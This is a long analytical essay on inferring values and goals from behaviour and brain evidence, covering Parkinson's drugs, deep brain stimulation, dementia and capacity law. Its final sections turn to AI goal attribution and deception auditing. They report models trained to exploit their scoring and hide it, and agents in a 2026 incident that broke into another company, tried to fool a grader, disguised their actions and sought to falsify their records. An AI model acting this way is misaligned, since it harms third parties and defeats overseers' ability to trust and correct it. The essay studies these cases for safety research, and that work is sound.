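The skin conductance results added evidence of reduced emotion that didn't depend on what patients said. But they hardly help us choose between Roskies and her critics, because we'd expect a weak response on either view. A patient should respond weakly to a picture of cruelty if he believes cruelty is wrong but the damage has cut this belief off from his emotions. He should also respond weakly if he no longer believes cruelty is wrong and only remembers that people say it is.

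EVR's life history showed that vmPFC damage affects conduct, and the studies of moral dilemmas showed that it also affects certain moral judgments. Researchers used the damage to choose whom to test, but the finding came from the patients' answers. They could gather more evidence of this kind by asking patients what they themselves ought to do in a real situation, then making it easy to do and seeing whether they do it. They could repeat the test over many months with patients like EVR, whose damage is stable. In frontotemporal dementia the damage spreads, so the person may change between tests.

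## When illness or treatment changes what a person pursues

Brain damage seemed to take away commitments that EVR had kept for years, but some illnesses and treatments give a person something new to pursue. A physical cause isn't enough to show that the new pursuit doesn't reflect what the person values, because the values she has held all her life also have causes in the brain. Relatives may still discount the new behaviour as evidence of her values when doctors know its physical cause.

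### Gambling and shopping on Parkinson's drugs

People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose brain cells that produce dopamine, which makes their movements slow and stiff. Many take dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors. Some of these patients start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these behaviours impulse control disorders.

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and found at least one of these four disorders in 17.1% of those taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of the others. When the study was first presented at a conference, MDedge reported rates of 3.5% and 1.6% for pathological gambling, and 7.2% and 2.9% for compulsive buying. In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) found similar overall rates of 15.4% and 6.9% in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*.

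These figures leave a lot of doubt about whether the drug caused any one patient's compulsive buying. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 40% of the patients who bought compulsively on an agonist (2.9 of every 7.2) would have done so without it.

*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) gives better evidence because it followed patients over time. Among 306 people who had no impulse control disorder at the start, 51.5% of those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist developed one within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never had. If the two groups would otherwise have had the same risk, the drug would account for about three quarters of the cases among people who took it. The 12.4% figure is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 4.8% to 30%, so the drug's share could be as low as 42% or as high as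 91%. The disease alone probably isn't responsible, since two studies found no more of these symptoms in untreated patients than in healthy people.

One possible explanation is that agonists change how people learn from winning and losing. Untreated patients tend to learn poorly from rewards and normally from punishments, and the drugs reverse this. Suppose a bet wins £10 four times out of ten and loses £10 the other six times, an average loss of £2. A man who revises his estimate $V$ of the bet after each result, as in Q-learning, will settle near −£2 if he gives good and bad surprises equal weight. If the drug makes him give good surprises twice the weight, his estimate will settle where the upward and downward revisions balance:

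$$0.4\times2\times(10-V)=0.6\times(V+10),\qquad V\approx1.4$$

In this model, the drug makes him expect to gain £1.40 from a bet that loses money, without making him care more about money or excitement. An observer who saw only his bets could easily mistake this for a new love of risk. The model can't explain every case, since many compulsive gamblers know that they are losing, but it shows how knowing a mechanism could help separate a change in belief from a change in values.

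### What happens when patients take less of the drug

The disorders in the French study gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists. In an earlier analysis of the same cohort, Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017) found that the disorders remained common even after patients cut their daily dose by more than half. Unless patients stopped completely, they still had significantly more of these disorders than patients who had never taken agonists.

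Other results suggest recovery is less dependable. *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* followed 78 patients with a disorder for an average of 4.4 years, and 53.8% of them still had one at the end. But their doctors had considered withdrawing the agonist in only 19.2% of cases, so the result mostly reflects patients who stayed on it. Some patients improve without stopping the drug. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD* reported second interviews with 28 patients after at least a year. Fourteen had improved and eight had got worse, and only one had stopped the drug completely between the interviews.

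Experts recommend gradually reducing the agonist, but *Guidelines for Parkinson's disease management part II* notes that there are no high-quality controlled studies of treatment, so it is hard to tell whether a patient recovered because of the change in medication. Psychiatric Times describes seven patients who began gambling within a month of a dose increase. Six of them stopped after switching to ropinirole, but ropinirole is also a dopamine agonist. Weintraub's team found impulse control disorders in 15.5% of patients taking it, close to the 17.7% for pramipexole, the other common agonist. The patients might have stopped partly because their families had found out and were watching the bank account.

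The timing is also often less clear than it was for these seven. In one study, half of the patients who developed a disorder did so more than 23 months after starting an agonist, and by then much else in their lives could have changed.

Stopping the drug doesn't simply restore the person's earlier motivation, because the disease affects motivation too. In one study, patients who stopped agonists had fewer compulsive behaviours but became more apathetic. If a man stops gambling and also stops wanting to see his friends, his indifference to them is no better evidence of what he values than his gambling was.

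For some patients, the drug may strengthen an old tendency instead of creating a new one. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* reports that, in a Spanish cohort, patients with these behaviours were more likely than other patients to have a history of impulse control disorders and to have had an impulsive personality before their illness. So doctors need to know both when a patient started the drug and how he behaved before then.

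### A new taste in music

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. Doctors can switch it off, which should make it easier to test whether it causes a change. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., a 59-year-old man who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens on both sides. He also received behavioural therapy, and within six months his symptoms went from extremely severe to mild.

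Around that time, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. Music had never been important to him, and for decades he had liked the same Dutch songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else. When the stimulator's battery ran down or it was accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

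An earlier report of the case was titled *The 'Johnny Cash' compulsion*, but the 2014 paper argues that Mr B.'s listening was not a compulsion. He enjoyed the music, felt no anxiety before playing it and didn't mind when he couldn't. He seems to have really liked the music, and perhaps even valued it, since he felt strongly about it and it shaped what he did for years.

How the stimulation produced the change is less clear. Discover's *Brain Stimulation Makes Man A Johnny Cash Fan?* suggests that relief from Mr B.'s symptoms might have given him a new outlook on life, in which case any effective treatment could have had a similar result. Mantione and colleagues also consider this kind of explanation, because he had become much more confident and the songs seemed to suit him. His return to the Rolling Stones doesn't rule out this explanation, since the relief might also have ended when the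 stimulation stopped. A better test would be to switch off the stimulator without telling him and see whether Cash lost his appeal before the anxiety came back. The earlier report mentions a double-blind phase with sham stimulation, but the 2014 paper gives no results from one.

One patient can't show how common such changes are. In Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually stimulate a different region, the subthalamic nucleus. Most studies have found that stimulating it reduces compulsive behaviour, probably because patients then need less medication, but it may cause or worsen the behaviour in a minority of patients.

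### Doing what one says is wrong

In behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, the frontal and temporal lobes gradually degenerate, and a patient's personality and social behaviour change. Some patients steal, drive dangerously, assault people or make unwanted sexual advances. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which patients rated acts from "not wrong" to "severely wrong". Their awareness of right and wrong was not significantly worse than that of healthy people or people with Alzheimer's disease.

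In a second study, however, 90% of the patients approved of pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people, compared with 45% of healthy people and 45% of people with Alzheimer's. The patients also decided faster and reported less discomfort. The three groups gave similar answers when saving the five required only flipping a switch. So the patients may know the rules but care less about the people the rules protect. On the surface account, some of them have probably lost a value, even though they would still pass a questionnaire about it.

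Other tests suggest that a single new desire may not explain the patients' behaviour. In the card task, they kept choosing the losing decks, as patients with vmPFC damage do. But in a task where each pump of a virtual balloon earns money until the balloon bursts, they stopped pumping earlier than healthy people did. A new taste for risk could explain the first result but not the second. Trouble learning from experience would fit both better, since the patients didn't improve with practice at either task.

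Darby, Edersheim and Price ask in *What Patients With Behavioral-Variant Frontotemporal Dementia Can Teach Us About Moral Responsibility* whether these patients are responsible for what they do. On a common view, people are responsible if they can respond to reasons. Darby and his colleagues argue that this view can't decide these cases if it treats responding to reasons as a single ability. Several separate capacities contribute to it, and the disease impairs many of them, so a patient may respond to some reasons and not others, or in one situation and not another.

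The same approach can help us infer what a patient values. Suppose he takes chocolate from a shop while admitting that stealing is wrong. If he would leave it when a police officer was beside him, he can control himself, and he no longer seems to care enough about the shopkeeper's loss. If he would take it anyway, he may be unable to stop, and the theft is weaker evidence about whether he cares. Either way, he could deserve less blame than a healthy thief. So finding that someone isn't responsible for an act doesn't show whether he lost a value or the ability to act on it.

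Brain scans help here mainly with diagnosis. Doctors often mistake this dementia for depression or another psychiatric illness, especially when ordinary tests of thinking are normal. One patient did badly only on the card task at first. Over the next 12 months, their thinking and behaviour declined markedly, and scans showed the frontal lobe was shrinking. As in EVR's case, a diagnosis makes it less likely that the person has simply stopped caring about the family.

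### Former values in Alzheimer's disease

A person with Alzheimer's disease may stop acting on an old value without deciding against it. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether the old value should still guide her care. One of his examples is Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and gives family heirlooms to neighbours and friends. She enjoys this very much, but keeping the heirlooms in the family used to mean a lot to her. When her daughter reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject.

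The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a person's current convictions should normally settle what is good for her, so far as this depends on her own attitudes. Once she no longer has a coherent view of what makes her life as a whole go well, he thought we should rely on her earlier convictions instead. In "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska argued that Dworkin set the standard too high. Jaworska held that a person values something if she can give some explanation of why it is good and recognises that better reasons could change her mind. A person's values also usually affect what makes her proud or ashamed, and none of this requires a view of her whole life.

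Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things in this sense. Jaworska concluded that we should go by the values they have now, as we would for anyone else whose values have changed. In later work she lowered the standard again, to the capacity to care about something, which requires a lasting pattern of emotion and attention but no judgment about what is good.

Franklin-Hall agrees that Jaworska makes a strong case for simpler attitudes but objects to how she and Dworkin use former values. If former values matter, he argues, it is odd for them to count for nothing until a person loses a general ability and then suddenly become decisive. He proposes considering each value separately. Someone has revised a value only if she can still understand what she used to care about and why. If she can't, the old value remains her last real judgment, and it can count alongside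 whatever she enjoys now.

| View | When a former value counts | What follows for Ms Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Rebecca Dresser | Never, if she can no longer care about the thing | Only her present interests matter |
| Dworkin | When she has no coherent view of her life as a whole | Her old wish to keep the heirlooms probably counts |
| Jaworska | When she can no longer value, or later care about, anything | Her wish to make others happy decides |
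| Franklin-Hall | When she can no longer reflect critically on that particular value | It depends on whether she still understands why the heirlooms mattered |

One difficulty for Franklin-Hall's proposal is that healthy people can also lose their sense of why they once valued something. A man of fifty may have no idea what he saw in a band he worshipped at fourteen, but nobody would still act on his teenage opinion of it. Franklin-Hall could reply that the man can still think critically about his old enthusiasm, even if he can't feel it again. That seems right, but an observer then has to find out what someone could understand with some help, which a single conversation may not show. Ms Bell's joke, for example, might mean that she has moved on, or it might hide her confusion.

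Ms Bell's daughter could learn more by bringing out an heirloom, telling its story and asking who should have it. A scan showing advanced Alzheimer's disease would make it more likely that Ms Bell had lost the value rather than reconsidered it, but it wouldn't show which of her old values she could still think about.

These views are mainly about what is good for Ms Bell, which is a separate question from what she values today. Franklin-Hall can accept that she no longer cares about keeping the heirlooms and still think her former concern is relevant to what is good for her.

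### Protecting a patient's values in law

Courts and doctors face a similar problem when a patient refuses treatment. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, allows treatment without consent only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes the patient unable to understand the relevant information, to retain it, to use or weigh it, or to communicate a decision. The impairment alone is not enough for a finding of incapacity.

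Assessors of capacity must judge how a patient decides, not whether they like her decision. Craigie (2013), in *Capacity, value neutrality and the ability to consider the future*, explains that this approach protects patients whose values differ from their doctors'. As a judge put it in 2004, a patient's view "may reflect a difference in values rather than an absence of competence". The separate Mental Health Act 1983 gives less protection, because doctors can use it to treat a mental disorder against a patient's will even if she has capacity.

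Craigie thinks the simplest way to apply the Mental Capacity Act, which is to go by what the patient values at the time, misses some serious problems. A man in a manic phase of bipolar disorder may act as he currently wants to, and a woman with anorexia may reason well from her overwhelming wish not to gain weight. Both might later think that something else should have motivated them. Looking at their values over a longer period could reveal that their ability to evaluate was impaired, even though their reasoning was consistent at the time.

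A longer view can also reveal mistaken beliefs about the future. Craigie discusses a woman whose husband left her after surgeons had amputated both her legs. Doctors judged that she had the capacity to refuse life-saving treatment, and she died. Critics of the decision argue that she couldn't imagine a life without her partner, and that therapy might have corrected her expectations. If so, her refusal was better evidence of her despair than of how much she would have valued the life ahead of her.

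To use this longer view in law, assessors would have to say how much weight a patient should give to her future. Some philosophers, such as Thomas Nagel, think reason requires people to care about their future because it is part of one continuous life. Many economists treat concern for the future as one preference among others. Derek Parfit thought that the connection between a person now and her later self comes in degrees, so giving her future less weight need not be irrational.

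If the economists are right, an assessor who finds that a patient lacks capacity because she neglects her future is overruling one of the patient's values. Craigie concludes that the longer view is relevant to such decisions, particularly in mental illness, but that it weakens the protection the Act gives to people with unusual values, which she sees as a moral dilemma. A brain scan can't resolve it, because doctors may agree completely about a patient's brain and still disagree about whether she has to care how she will feel in five years.

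### When a change is the person's own

Showing that a brain change caused a behaviour is not enough to conclude that the behaviour doesn't reflect the person's values. Four other kinds of evidence are commonly relevant: whether the behaviour began with the illness or treatment, whether it stops when the cause is removed, whether it conflicts with the person's earlier conduct, and what the person thinks of it.

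The date a behaviour began and its disappearance when the person stops taking a drug are evidence about its cause. If doctors already know that the drug started the behaviour, they learn little more from either about whether the person values it. For example, if Barak had depression, and his concern for Abby returned with an antidepressant and faded without it, few people would say that the drug had given him a false value.

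Some patients who take Parkinson's drugs respond by painting or writing intensely. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that 14.7% of patients reported excessive hobbies of some kind, compared with 4.2% who reported pathological gambling. One patient might gamble, hide his losses and beg his doctor for help, while another might plan his week around painting and be sorry to give it up. The same drug could have caused both changes, and both might end if the men stopped taking it. The gambler resembles Watson's kleptomaniac, who is moved by a desire he sees nothing good in, but the painter seems to value painting.

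A conflict with earlier conduct is a reason to doubt a change, but not a conclusive one. People abandon old commitments for good reasons, sometimes because an illness has made them think about how to spend the time they have left. Franklin-Hall's question is useful outside dementia too. A man who can explain why he used to save every penny, and why he now prefers to travel, has probably changed his mind. If he can't explain it, or denies that anything has changed, the drug is a more likely cause.

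The person's own view of the change is important, but the treatment may have influenced it. Mr B. called himself "Mr. B. II" and thought he was an improved version, but he formed this opinion under stimulation. A patient who thanks her doctors after forced treatment may do so because the treatment changed what she cares about. Where it is safe, doctors could ask the same questions with the treatment on and off. If a patient rejects his gambling in both conditions, that is strong evidence that he doesn't value it. If he rejects it only when he is off the drug, the brain findings can't show which answer to trust, because each answer comes from a brain in a particular condition.

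A statement made in advance would help with such disagreements. Before starting an agonist, a patient could write down what he wants his doctor and family to do if he begins to gamble, and whether they should react differently if he takes up painting.

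## Attributing goals to artificial agents

Someone studying an artificial agent knows less about what it is likely to want than doctors know about a man with Parkinson's disease who starts to gamble, because doctors already know a lot about what people usually want. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain the difference in terms of beliefs, desires and actions. An observer who knows two of these can often work out the third. Biologists can be fairly sure that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody knows what drives a language model (a network trained on huge amounts of text) has, if it has any, so an observer who sees only its actions has to guess both its beliefs and its desires.

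The same two unknowns made it hard to explain why the walker gave up lunch with her colleagues, but the biology people share narrowed the possible explanations. It is one reason to dismiss Armstrong and Mindermann's suggestion that she might want to ruin her health but be bad at it, since few people want that. It is much less clear which goals would be strange for a language model.

A language model's beliefs are harder to pin down than a person's. If its instructions describe an odd situation, the model may believe the description or may treat it as role-play. It is also hard to separate what a chatbot says from what it does. If a person says a safe is empty and then opens it to take the money, her action shows what she really believes. When a chatbot contradicts itself, there are only two conflicting statements and no separate action to show which one it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda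 think that models that act, for example by writing and running software, may give better evidence.

Unlike with a human brain, researchers can record everything that happens inside an artificial network, change any part of that activity, and rerun the network from exactly the same starting point.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used this access to study the model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a text map of a square grid showing the walls, its own position and a goal square, and it moved one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like. The team made ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid. Because the model could see the whole map,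 the researchers could work out the best moves exactly.

All of the model's moves were optimal on open grids, compared with 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model probably did not succeed through a simple bias, such as a tendency to move right.

The researchers then added a key to some grids. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games. But its behaviour does not show whether it had a weak desire for keys or a false belief that this key might be useful. Telling the model plainly that the key opened nothing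 would help distinguish these explanations.

### Reading the model's map

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity just before it began to reason in writing, and trained a probe to identify what was in each square of the grid. A probe that was a small neural network got about 70% of squares right. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activity, did much worse.

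The resulting maps usually marked the right area for the goal but spread it over several squares, and they showed the walls poorly. The single most likely square for the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues used these maps to re-examine the model's mistakes. Suppose the goal is up and to the right, but the model's internal map places it up and to the left. A step to the left is then a mistake on the real grid but a good move on the internal map, so the model could be pursuing the goal with a false belief about the goal's location. On average, 57.9% of mistaken moves were optimal on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in full mazes. They conclude that many of the failures came from a poor map and are not evidence that the model lacked the goal.

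Ideally, internal evidence would separate beliefs from desires in this way, but the evidence here is weaker than the 57.9% suggests. On the largest grids, 21.3% of moves were mistakes, and the decoded map accounted for 60.1% of them, or about 13% of all moves. But the model's moves fitted the decoded map no better than they fitted the real grid (78.5% against 78.7%), so the decoded map must also have made roughly 13% of moves look like mistakes when they were correct. Averaged over all grid sizes, the moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%).

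The researchers think this happened because they had reduced a blurred map to one best guess. When they allowed several candidate squares for the model and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates makes any move more likely to count as good. It would be more convincing to show that each map explained the model's mistakes better than a map decoded from a different run.

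Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time using activity from after the written reasoning and 41.5% using activity from before it, compared with 25% for a random guess. For longer sequences, activity from before the reasoning was more informative, and the probe got the next five moves right 7.3% of the time. Five independent guesses would all be right only 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because paths often continue in a straight line. If each move repeated the previous one 60% of the time, guessing one direction for all five moves would succeed about 3.2% of the time ($0.25\times0.6^4$).

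### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Like a brain scan, a probe can pick up activity that has no influence on the choice. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues took activity from a run in which the goal or the model was in a different place and inserted it into the current run. If the model used that activity to choose its moves, the moves should have changed.

Changing one layer of the network, at the points where the probes had read the map, did not affect the model's choices. They changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the grid or immediately before the model's answer. Replacing everything the network has computed about a grid is close to showing it a different grid, so we can learn little from this result about the map the probes had found. The researchers call these experiments preliminary. Experiments on other networks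 have given clearer results. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello had an internal picture of the board that affected its predictions.

The researchers had told the model to reach the goal square, so even a perfect map wouldn't have revealed what it was pursuing. The probes decode beliefs and plans, which can help explain why an agent failed to reach a goal once we assume it has that goal. Bellot and colleagues' results imply that knowing an agent's beliefs would also make its behaviour easier to predict in new conditions.

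### Whether there is a definite goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either behaviour or probes can measure goals objectively. One behavioural method counts an agent as pursuing a goal to the extent that it acts as if choosing the best way to reach that goal. In their running example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, all routes are equally good, so a mouse searching for it looks the same as one wandering about.

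Some of these problems have technical solutions. Tom Everitt and colleagues, for instance, first measure what an agent can do and then how fully it uses those abilities for a task. This helps distinguish an agent that can't reach a goal from one that isn't trying.

Identifying the exact goal is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only the protein in it, and each added detail describes a slightly different goal. Other agents make the problem worse. If two mice are competing and one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

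Researchers can train probes on examples, so they don't need to define a goal exactly. But Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the same goal can take very different forms in different systems, or even within one system. They also think that a goal can depend partly on things outside the agent. For example, a mouse might be looking for cheese but be aware only of searching for something yellow.

Researchers supported the argument about internal form with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifiers did no better than chance.

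A much simpler case shows how this can happen. Imagine networks that multiply their input by one weight and then by another, where some have learned to multiply by 6 and others by −6.

| Weights | What the network does |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Multiplies by 6 |
| −2 and −3 | Multiplies by 6 |
| 2 and −3 | Multiplies by −6 |
| −2 and 3 | Multiplies by −6 |

A linear classifier given the two weights can't separate the first pair of networks from the second, but comparing their outputs when the input is 1 does. A more flexible classifier could also learn the pattern in this example, but real networks have many more weights and equivalent ways to arrange them.

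So the experiment is good evidence that a task is hard to read from the weights of separately trained networks. It is weaker evidence against probes like those in the maze study, which read the activity of a single network with fixed weights. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that their choice of classifiers might explain the failure.

The objection about exact goals also applies to people. Perhaps nobody could say whether the walker values her health, a long life or being strong enough to lift her grandchildren, but we can still find out whether she walks only to please her partner. Similarly, we can compare two proposed goals for an artificial agent wherever they lead to different actions, without assuming that either description is complete. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using existing measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. They recommend watching agents in realistic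 simulations, which is also a good way to make such comparisons.

### Calibrating a probe

The calibration objection also applies to probes, because researchers have to train them on cases where they already know the answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that we don't have enough clear examples to test a probe meant to detect when an AI system is deliberately deceiving people.

A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, might want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it might just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a learned response. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably also learned a response, and a model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. A probe that detects both of these models might miss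 one that plans to deceive its developers.

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and sometimes they write that they intend to deceive. Such cases are easy to label, but they all contain words about deception, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect those words rather than deception. Suppose the probe responds to 95% of deceptive answers with written plans and 5% of honest answers. It would do very well in testing, but if it detects only the words, it will also respond to just 5% of deceptive answers without written plans. In that case, finding no response would not change the probability of unwritten deception.

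Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by building the agents themselves. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who walked to 24 places, comparable to shops in a real town. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and a list of places it believed were open. All the places were in fact open, so any belief that one was closed was false.

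The researchers trained a network to infer pedestrians' preferences and beliefs from their repeated journeys. It inferred beliefs by comparing a pedestrian's usual journeys with recent ones. A pedestrian who stopped going to a place they had often visited might believe that it had closed. When the researchers edited the inferred preferences, the predicted destination changed to match. Marking a place as closed made it a less likely destination, though the effect was complex.

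Doering and colleagues don't claim that behaviour alone identifies beliefs and desires. They could check their network's output only because they had created the pedestrians. Their edits changed the observer's description of a pedestrian but not the pedestrian itself. It is unclear how well the method would work on a language model, which wasn't built with separate beliefs and desires.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

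Researchers can also train an unwanted behaviour into a language model and see whether someone else can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. But such an exercise is a poor way to measure what each tool contributes, because people can't repeat it once they know the answer.

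In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could start afresh each time. They trained versions of a language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The investigator could always chat with the model and sometimes had another tool as well. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses after each investigation.

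| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | How often a guess was right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the model had to accept | 51.6% |
| Answers after changing the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's outputs, with a second AI system supplying a wide range of prompts. The five tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, these tools made the investigator slightly worse.

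One internal tool, a sparse autoencoder, separates a network's activity into features that people can try to interpret. One model opposed AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Some of the autoencoder's features related to regulation, which led the investigator to ask about it. But the investigator discovered the opposition in 15 of 16 attempts by giving the model texts to continue.

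The investigator also failed to use some good internal evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make models more honest by adding a pattern of activity that distinguishes honest from dishonest answers. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. A patient's opinion of gambling can similarly change with his medication. In both cases, it isn't safe to assume that the altered state reveals the truth.

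Unlike most of the brain-scan studies, this study measured how much internal evidence added to behavioural evidence. The answer could change with better investigators, or with behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training. The researchers note that deliberately trained behaviours may leave clearer traces inside a network, so internal tools might do even worse on accidental ones. Finding a behaviour also doesn't show why the model does it. A model that always flatters people might be pursuing their approval, or might only have learned a style of writing.

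### Motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain the agents' motives in detail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

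METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the program that scored their exercises worked, not to steal the answers. The investigators had records of the actions and written reasoning of about 1,300 agents, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

The agents' situation supports this conclusion. Many were already confident, correctly, that their exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had also found a way to produce the right answers without solving the exercises, so stealing answers would have gained them little. But they believed the scoring program would check how they got their answers, so they had a reason to find out how it worked if they wanted to fool it.

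Their belief was false, because OpenAI hadn't included that check. They could apparently have submitted their answers and passed. An observer who assumed they knew this would have struggled to explain why they went on to attack another company. Their written reasoning showed what they believed, and their actions then made sense as attempts to get a passing score.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces its actions, and an agent that expects someone to read it has a motive to mislead. There is some evidence that these agents' reasoning was candid. Many wanted to falsify the records of what they had done but showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, and some seemed to think the scoring program wouldn't see it.

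METR also gives several reasons for caution:

- About 7% of the records contained actions that agents had successfully disguised. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.
- Some messages and activity were missing.
- The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they were misleading it.
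- The investigators couldn't test the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

The purpose of the attack also doesn't fully explain why each agent joined. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but would help the others. They may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions, and one researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain cases. New tests in a closed simulation could help distinguish between these explanations.

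| Why an agent joins | It learns that the scoring program won't check its method | Other agents stop asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| It wants a passing score for itself | It submits its answer and stops | It carries on if it still needs the information |
| It wants to help the other agents | It tells them, then stops if they no longer need help | It carries on if they would still benefit |
| It follows any request it receives | It carries on while the requests continue | It stops |

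These tests need only the agents' behaviour, as long as the agents believe what they learn and don't realise they are being tested. A probe could help check both conditions, if researchers had first shown that it worked on agents whose beliefs they already knew.
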